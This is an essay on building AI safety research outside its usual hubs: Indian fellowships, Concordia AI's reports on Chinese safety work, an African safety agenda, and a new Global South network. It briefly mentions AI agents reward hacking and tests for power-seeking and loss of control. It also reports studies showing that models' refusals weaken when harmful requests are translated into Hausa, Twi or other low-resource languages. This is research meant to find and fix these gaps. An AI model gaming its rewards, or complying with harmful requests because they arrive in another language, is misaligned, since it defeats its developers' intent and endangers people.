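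In June 2024, Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative that Impact Academy incubated, launched a two-month, full-time fellowship in which aspiring alignment researchers worked on a technical project with mentors from leading labs and institutions. It also planned an online course for that summer. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited applications from Indians living abroad as well as those in India, which was sensible because many Indian researchers have left the country.

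Impact Academy then offered to place people directly with employers. Its *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024) advertised three to six months of funded, full-time research with organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI, Conjecture and the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows would work in person, visas permitting, and those who did well could expect chances to stay on. Employers in this field rely heavily on having worked with a candidate when hiring, so a placement may help an unknown engineer from India more than another course would.

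Selection took four to six weeks, according to a notice on Opportunities for Africans, and the programme included a bootcamp with individual mentoring. Fellows' pay depended on where they lived. Another listing site, andpurpose.world, mentions high scores in standard science tests and success in competitive exams as signs of a good candidate. These criteria suit India, where more than a million people a year sit the main engineering entrance exam, and they can identify strong candidates whom nobody in the hubs has met. They also favour students whose families could pay for coaching, and exams, unlike research, use questions with known answers.

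Impact Academy promised $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, ten times what the Cape Town organisers offered. The fellowship was open to applicants worldwide, and the announcement reserved no places for Indians. The announcement described a plan, so we can't tell from it how many fellows came from India or stayed with their hosts.

#### Questions that the hubs have neglected

Researchers in India could also choose problems that people in Berkeley and London have overlooked. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that India, Singapore and some other Global South countries could affect whether dangerous AI emerges. Developers might train powerful models in data centres there, or hire people there to rate models' answers, a common way of training models to behave as intended. Local companies could modify powerful models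 that anyone can download. Their governments could influence international rules, as Global South countries did on climate change and drug patents.

The point about downloadable models has become stronger since 2023, because Chinese companies now publish models much closer to the best in the world. The point about human raters is weaker wherever developers have replaced them with automated scoring. Most of these questions are about governance, so they would suit an Indian lawyer or policy researcher better than a machine-learning engineer.

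Funders gave experts on Indian policy little encouragement. Abungu and colleagues noted that when Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, advertised AI policy jobs in 2023, it preferred specialists in the United States, the EU, Britain and China.

#### Better-paid work on capabilities

The funding appeal *AI Championship affirmed by Prof Stuart Russell* argues that Indian culture, school curricula and the glamour of the industry steer gifted teenagers towards building AI and away from making it safe. The organiser had held 10 workshops for children in the sixth to eighth grades and asked for $318,990, with a first goal of 50 workshops in 10 cities.

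The diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy is slow because a twelve-year-old needs about ten years to become a researcher. The same money would pay for 15 fellows at the Cape Town programme's cost per fellow. Workshops also cannot change the jobs available to graduates. Companies that build AI have far more posts than alignment organisations, usually with better pay and without a move to another continent.

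Araujo's worry that outreach might supply workers to AI companies applies less in India and China, because many of the people organisers approach there already build AI.

### Concordia AI and Chinese safety research

Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described it in the talk *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It surveys Chinese research and policy, tests models, and holds meetings for Chinese and foreign experts.

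In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted almost 90 Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI over six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial part of them. The topics included making language models forget dangerous knowledge, preventing misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for signs of power-seeking. Concordia judged that the relevance and quality of the work had risen substantially.

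The count of eleven groups comes from an older edition of the report, and Concordia released a new one in July 2026. The count also includes safety research that is only partly alignment, such as work to stop chatbots from explaining how to make chemical weapons, since a chatbot that does this may be doing exactly what its user intends. Even so, eleven groups make up a real research community, compared with about five full-time researchers in Brazil in the year of the count.

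Some of the later work is closer to alignment. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered papers on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. The American company OpenAI had popularized the term in 2023, and Chinese researchers adopted it. In October 2026 the newsletter reported on how the company DeepSeek tries to reduce reward hacking, in which AI agents score well without doing what the developers wanted. Nobody had to persuade DeepSeek that this matters, because reward hacking makes a product worse. The same issue mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. But departments vary widely in size, so these examples do not show how fast the work has grown.

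Despite more research, Concordia reported in May 2026 that models' safety against loss of control, the risk closest to alignment, was stagnating in its own tests, while safeguards against misuse were improving. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If these tests are sound, Chinese researchers have plenty of alignment problems to study in models built in China.

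Concordia also holds a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) mentions the 2025 forum. The 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab. Their topics included open models and self-improving AI. Such a meeting can start collaborations between senior people, but it does less for a doctoral student who needs a supervisor. It is hard to know how much Chinese research Concordia has caused, since many groups could have found the same problems by reading foreign papers.

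### Priorities set in China

Chinese institutions have set up their own AI safety organisations. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, has invited companies to register for safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

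State security bodies also help set priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a standards group led by Zhou Bowen. One of the group's vice-chairs is an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of frontier AI and for countries to recognise one another's test results. The standards committee's priorities for the year included AI agents, human-like chatbots and the protection of personal data.

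These priorities overlap only partly with those of alignment researchers in Berkeley or London. In a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control. It gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. In September 2026, however, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

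Young people in China seem less worried about AI than those in India. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), about 13 per cent of Generation Z in China called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 40 per cent in both India and the United States. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* found that 43 per cent of students at elite Chinese universities opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported one.

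A reader of the Alignment Forum version of *Survey* questioned how well such answers compare across countries. One of the researchers replied that they had translated questions from Western surveys to allow direct comparison. Even with perfect translation, the answers would be hard to compare, because a Chinese student could fear advanced AI and still oppose a pause that would preserve America's lead. Neither survey covers working researchers, whose answers differed little by region in the AI Impacts results. But an organiser recruiting Chinese students would probably do better with a technical problem such as reward hacking than with a call for a pause.

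### Export controls, suspicion and language

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese organisations are working around the shortage of computing power. For alignment researchers, the controls mainly hinder experiments that involve training large models. In companies short of chips, safety teams must also compete for them with teams whose products bring in money.

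In October 2026 Concordia wrote that China's new AI export controls would not end the release of open models. Continued releases would help alignment researchers outside China, who can examine the internals of open Chinese models but not those of closed American ones.

Export law can also affect hiring. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a company may need a licence before a Chinese researcher can work on certain systems. The rules largely exempt research intended for publication. A Chinese alignment researcher may therefore find it much easier to write a paper with an American professor than to get a job at an American AI company, where much of the most advanced alignment work happens.

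Suspicion between the United States and China can prevent collaborations that the law allows, though nobody can count the ones that were never proposed. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, begins its analysis with how China's advanced AI threatens American national security. Given such concerns, an American lab might avoid a Chinese collaborator for fear of criticism, and a Chinese researcher might worry about how foreign funding would look at home.

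The case for working together depends partly on the subject. Joint tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may require each side to share dangerous details. Research on reward hacking involves fewer such details, and both countries benefit if neither deploys AI that its developers cannot control. A model that reliably does what its developers intend may also be more useful to an army. That is a reason for care in sharing methods, but it applies equally to the alignment papers that researchers already publish.

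Some high-level contact continues. China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* alongside people from Apollo Research and the Alan Turing Institute in London. These channels serve officials and established experts, so they offer little direct help to a student in Wuhan who wants an American mentor.

Language is another barrier, especially for standards, policy reports and company commitments, since Chinese machine-learning researchers publish most of their technical papers in English. The newsletter ChinAI translates some of these documents, and its readers vote on what to translate next. They chose CAICT's latest safety report by a wide margin, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Documents that lose the vote may never reach most English-speaking researchers.

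Translation can still leave misunderstandings because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. ChinAI therefore writes "Safety/Security". Readers who count every *anquan* report as alignment work will overestimate how much of it China does. But some of these reports discuss loss of control, which readers will miss if they dismiss them all as censorship or cybersecurity.

### Is "outreach" the right word?

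The word "outreach" implies that one group has research problems that another group needs to hear about. It fits the Indian programmes fairly well, since the course at IIT Delhi came from BlueDot and most of Impact Academy's named partners were in Britain and North America. It would fit less well if former fellows began to supervise students in India on problems of their own choosing.

In China, "exchange" would be a better description than "outreach". Local laboratories, companies and officials already decide which safety problems to study, and Concordia publishes an English newsletter about their work for foreign readers.

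One objection is that alignment may end up near the bottom of a local agenda, as loss of control did in the think tank's ranking. A researcher who thinks the risk is urgent has good reason to try to change her Chinese colleagues' minds, and that is a kind of outreach. But they might also change hers, for example by showing that agents already in use pose problems she had ignored. They are more likely to listen to her if she has read their work first.

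Calling this work "outreach" or "exchange" affects what funders pay for and how they judge it. A funder of outreach will count newcomers, while a funder of exchange could count joint papers, translated documents and tests that laboratories in both countries use. The word also affects who seems to be missing from the field. If the people counting alignment researchers do not know the Chinese groups, the researchers in those groups will seem absent, and a funder may pay for a beginners' course when a translator would be more useful.

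## The dispute over which risks count as AI safety

Which researchers seem missing from AI safety also depends on which risks the term covers. A lawyer in Kampala who studies how the police use facial recognition works on AI safety under a wide definition, but not under one limited to catastrophes caused by the most advanced models. Some researchers in the Global South argue that the narrow definition keeps people out, because newcomers have to join an agenda they had no part in setting. In 2025 Segun and 24 colleagues, including Abungu of ILINA, proposed an African agenda instead.

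### The African agenda

Seven of the 25 work at the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation that studies how countries use and regulate AI. Most of the others are at African universities and policy institutes, and four are at Oxford, Cambridge or Luxembourg. One works for Canada's International Development Research Centre, which helps fund the Global Center's main projects. None lists an alignment laboratory or a frontier model company as an employer, so the agenda comes mostly from outside the alignment community.

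Segun and colleagues sort the risks into three categories taken from the first *International AI Safety Report* but do not rank them.

| Category | Risks | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, manipulation of elections and public opinion, foreign influence, military misuse, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls | OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election |
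| Malfunction | Unreliable systems, bias | Facial recognition software had an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men |
| Systemic | Lost jobs, environmental damage | AI most threatens entry-level jobs, while India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two thirds of new workers |

One heading mentions "loss of control", but the examples under it are armed drones, mercenaries and terrorist propaganda, not AI systems that escape their developers' control. Segun and colleagues do not reject the hubs' concerns. They call the risks from frontier models universal but expect their effects to be unequal.

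Their main statistic comes from an index produced by the Global Center itself. In 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed (26.8 per cent), researchers found evidence of some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability by the government or anyone else. Only Kenya combined official policies, government action and work by independent groups. The researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure leaves out later work, such as South Africa's draft AI policy framework of 2024. It also counts any activity, whether or not it made AI safer.

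The evidence of harm is uneven. OpenAI's account of the Ghanaian case is good evidence, because the company could see what people had used its model to write. Segun and colleagues also claim that altered audio and bots spread false stories in Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC article whose headline is about candidates' academic qualifications. They also mention attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Those attacks show how dangerous false information can be, but not that AI has increased the danger.

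The agenda makes five proposals:

- African governments should base AI policy on human rights.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute, which would test African models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its risks.
- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
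- The African Union should hold a forum on AI safety every year for at least ten years.

Political leaders could use the early warning system to find their critics. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time so that the authorities, among others, could act quickly. Segun and colleagues warn elsewhere that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition and may misuse facial recognition, but the proposal does not seem to include any safeguard against similar misuse of the warning system.

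The agenda has already led to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the centre and the University of Cape Town followed the agenda with a multi-year grant for the hub, which two of the 25 lead.

### How a definition could keep people out

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published in July 2026, Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa argues that the usual definition of AI safety overlooks African problems. Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks arise from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological attack. Deployment risks arise from how institutions use the system, so a model that passes every laboratory test could still cause harm. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out people who work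 informally, or a welfare system may offer no way to appeal.

Orembo also argues that many safety measures rely on working institutions. A company's transparency report does little good in a country where no regulator, court or journalist can act on it. This matters even to people who care only about catastrophes, because a report that a model has become dangerous is useless if nobody can stop the model from being deployed.

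Researchers elsewhere have made similar complaints. In February 2025, the think tank Brookings held a webinar to open a series of essays on AI safety and the Global Majority (another name for the Global South). In the transcript, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student in Australia, called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that ignores the water and power that data centres use in the Pacific. Craig Ramlal, from the University of the West Indies, was more concerned about missing Creole data, power cuts and call-centre jobs. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish had no perfect translation for the term. Most of the region's bills called for transparency or risk assessments without specifying how companies should carry them out.

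But some speakers still focused on frontier models. Jam Kraprayoon, who covered Southeast Asia, talked mainly about how these models could help criminals, and Grace Chege of ILINA defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow. Replacing the hubs' agenda with a single "Global South agenda" would therefore leave some people in the Global South as dissatisfied as others are with the current one.

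Africa's official priorities are closer to Orembo's. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy, which groups risks into harm to the environment, faults such as bias and poor data protection, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. A civil servant working from this list would see little overlap with a course on models that deceive their developers.

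MATS provides the most direct evidence that applicants can be turned down because they disagree about risks, since its streams favoured applicants whose ranking of AI risks was close to its reference ranking. Its figures do not show whether applicants from the Global South differed more from that ranking, and the AI Impacts survey gives little reason to assume that people outside the hubs care less about catastrophe.

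The narrow agenda has also not left programmes short of applicants. The Cape Town fellowship had far more applicants than places, although its subject, cooperation between AI agents, comes from the existing field. A wider approach is in demand too. The Global Center planned its free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and took more than 1,000. We can't infer from either programme's popularity how many able researchers saw an advertisement for AI safety and decided it was not for them. Researchers could ask machine-learning students in Nairobi or Accra about this directly in a survey.

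The field's official definition is already fairly wide. The second *International AI Safety Report* covers jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as misuse, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). But Orembo points out that government safety institutes mostly test for weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control. The institutes' testing priorities and fellowships' funding choices therefore probably exclude more people than the official definition does.

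### Safety training in African languages

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they do most of this training in English. If the training fails in other languages, researchers who speak those languages can find problems that researchers in the hubs would miss.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (October 2026) reports an experiment in Hausa, a major West African language. Before tuning a model for safety, the researchers gave it 500 harmful prompts. It refused all of them, which would be a perfect score on a test that counted only refusals. But Gemini, used as a judge, rated 96.2 per cent of the answers as low quality and only two (0.4 per cent) as high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless prompts. It often failed to engage with the Hausa at all, so it appeared safe mainly because it could not write the language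 well enough to do harm.

*AfriGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem across ten African languages. English answers were usually both safe and well written, while many more of the African-language answers were neither. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a guard model, which labels text as safe or unsafe. With only 270 million parameters, it should need little compute to run, but it too worked better in English.

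*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusal in English, then checked how much of it appeared when harmful requests came in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10 per cent remained. The models represented literal translations and locally adapted versions of a request in almost the same way, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 is identical. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the requests without connecting them to refusal.

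The internal measurement does not prove that the models would have complied, because a model could refuse in Twi through a different internal process. But if a model has both the weak refusal signal and the poor Hausa of the first experiment, improving its Hausa could make it more dangerous, because it would then be able to answer harmful requests but still would not reliably refuse them.

Earlier studies suggest the same. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites a study in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of training data, but by only 20 per cent in those with little. In another study, GPT-4 and other leading models of the time were more likely to comply with harmful prompts when these were translated into languages with little training data.

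### Do catastrophic risks deserve priority?

One reply to Orembo is that a catastrophe would harm everyone. An engineered pandemic would kill people in Lagos as well as in San Francisco, and perhaps more people in places with weaker hospitals. Few people work on AI safety full-time, whereas governments, charities and journalists have studied surveillance and unemployment for decades. On this view, a new researcher in Nigeria should work on catastrophic risks for the same reasons as one in California, and directing her to local problems instead does not help her country.

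Kraprayoon made a version of this argument about cybercrime. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already cost Americans billions of dollars a year, and more capable models could help the centres copy voices and automate fraud. People in rich countries and in Southeast Asia therefore share an interest in testing those models. Kraprayoon added that the tests should draw on regional experts who know how the criminals work.

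Segun and colleagues accept that frontier risks are universal, so the dispute is mostly about which problems are neglected. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty external audits published in the past decade of AI systems in use across the Global South, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. The number of audits can't be compared with the number of researchers, and many people in rich countries study bias. Still, having so few audits makes it hard to argue that others already have these deployment risks under control.

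Even a funder who cares only about catastrophe should want to pay Hausa speakers to study safety training in their language. Anyone can translate a request for help with a weapon, so a weakness in one language puts everyone at risk. It is also an alignment problem in the strict sense, since a model that refuses in English and complies in Hausa is not doing what its developers intended.

The narrow view provides less reason to work on ordinary translation errors. Orembo mentions a UN scientific panel's finding that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Such a mistake could kill a patient but would not cause a global catastrophe, so a researcher who works only on catastrophic risks could reasonably leave it to health regulators. This works only where regulators can test the system.

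### Would a wider definition dilute the work?

Another reply is that the field has too few mentors and too little money to spread across every harm that involves AI. A fellowship that gave 10 of its 20 places to research on jobs and electronic waste would train half as many alignment researchers. A very wide definition would also make the word "safety" less informative, because a funder could spend a whole safety budget without paying for any work on dangerous models.

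Whether work on deployment risks takes money from alignment research depends partly on who funds it. The African Hub's money comes from development budgets and would probably not have gone to alignment research in Berkeley. Magaard argues that audits are rare because nobody is required to pay for them, not because people lack the skills, and that development funders could make an audit a condition of their grants. This would add work on deployment risks without taking money from alignment programmes. If Coefficient Giving paid for the same work out of its AI safety budget, it would have to cut something else.

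Whether a broader definition dilutes the field also depends on which risks people add. Research on model refusals in African languages would dilute it very little, because it uses much the same methods as other alignment research and needs speakers of those languages, who are scarce in the field's hubs. Electronic waste is a serious problem in Accra, where one dump receives an estimated 15,000 tons a year, but alignment researchers have no special ability to solve it. Segun and colleagues list both kinds of problem without ranking them, so their list doesn't help an organiser with 20 places decide what to leave out.

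When the police use facial recognition surveillance to find a protester, the system does what its users intend, so alignment research would not protect the protester and might make the system more useful to the police. AI governance researchers could help by studying how to restrict the system's sale or use. An alignment fellowship can therefore fairly exclude surveillance, but a fellowship that advertises itself as covering all of AI safety has less justification for doing so. Organisers could avoid some resentment by stating which risks they cover and why. This might also help recruit women, since the women in AE Studio's small sample were more likely to want other disciplines in the field.

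### Safety work and development work

Another distinction is between making AI safe and using it for development. An app that identifies crop diseases may help Malawian farmers more than any alignment paper, but building it doesn't make AI safer. An organiser who counted its developers as safety researchers would exaggerate the field's growth. On this view, African work belongs in AI safety when it is about whether systems behave as they should and whether people and institutions can keep control of them.

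The distinction is useful, but the Hausa experiment shows that it does not always hold. Teaching a model better Hausa looks like development work because it helps people use the model. But until the model can write good Hausa, nobody can tell whether it refuses harmful requests because of its safety training or because it cannot answer them. Safety researchers therefore need the development work, and developers who improve a model's Hausa without testing its refusals may create a new risk.

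In medicine, the same team may have to do both development work and safety work. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at an event in Delhi in February 2026. In some local languages, the phrase a pregnant woman uses to say her waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water", and an AI system may miss the emergency. A team that builds a health chatbot as development work is also doing safety work when it checks that the chatbot recognises this phrase, and only someone who knows the phrase would think to check.

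### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched on 20 February at the India AI Impact Summit. Five organisations founded the network: Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. It has fifteen members, including Masakhane, which works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

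The network uses the wider definition of safety. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

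The first project overlaps with what alignment researchers do, while the others are mostly about how people and institutions use AI. None is specifically about loss of control.

Aneja called the network's work "field building", but it differs from most field-building in Latin America and Africa. The network brings together organisations that already have staff and research agendas, so its founders do not need to persuade anyone in Berkeley to mentor them. It announced no fellowships for newcomers at its launch, so it offers a student in Kampala no obvious way into the field until one of its members hires or trains her.

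By June 2026 the network had announced a *Global South AI Safety Report*, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report will examine how people use AI in the Global South, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The organisers hope to publish the first edition before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. The report could supply the systematic evidence that Segun and colleagues lacked, particularly if it estimates how common each harm is. The network also asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to support local safety institutions and independent evaluation. The network does not seem to have published results from any of the five projects yet.

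The network may itself struggle to stay independent of companies. It told the UN that companies' reports on their own systems were not enough, but one of its members is the AI lab of Cognizant, an American technology company, and Microsoft promised at the launch to share data and invest in infrastructure. The network may need such help to test models in many languages. It could protect its credibility by publishing the terms of that help and letting researchers without company funding choose the tests.

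At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. At the summit, leading AI companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's AI programme, saw the network as a way to help them comply. Checking whether the companies keep these promises would be a good task for the networks to share. The network could start by testing whether the companies' models refuse harmful requests in Hausa as reliably as in English, and whether they still answer harmless ones.
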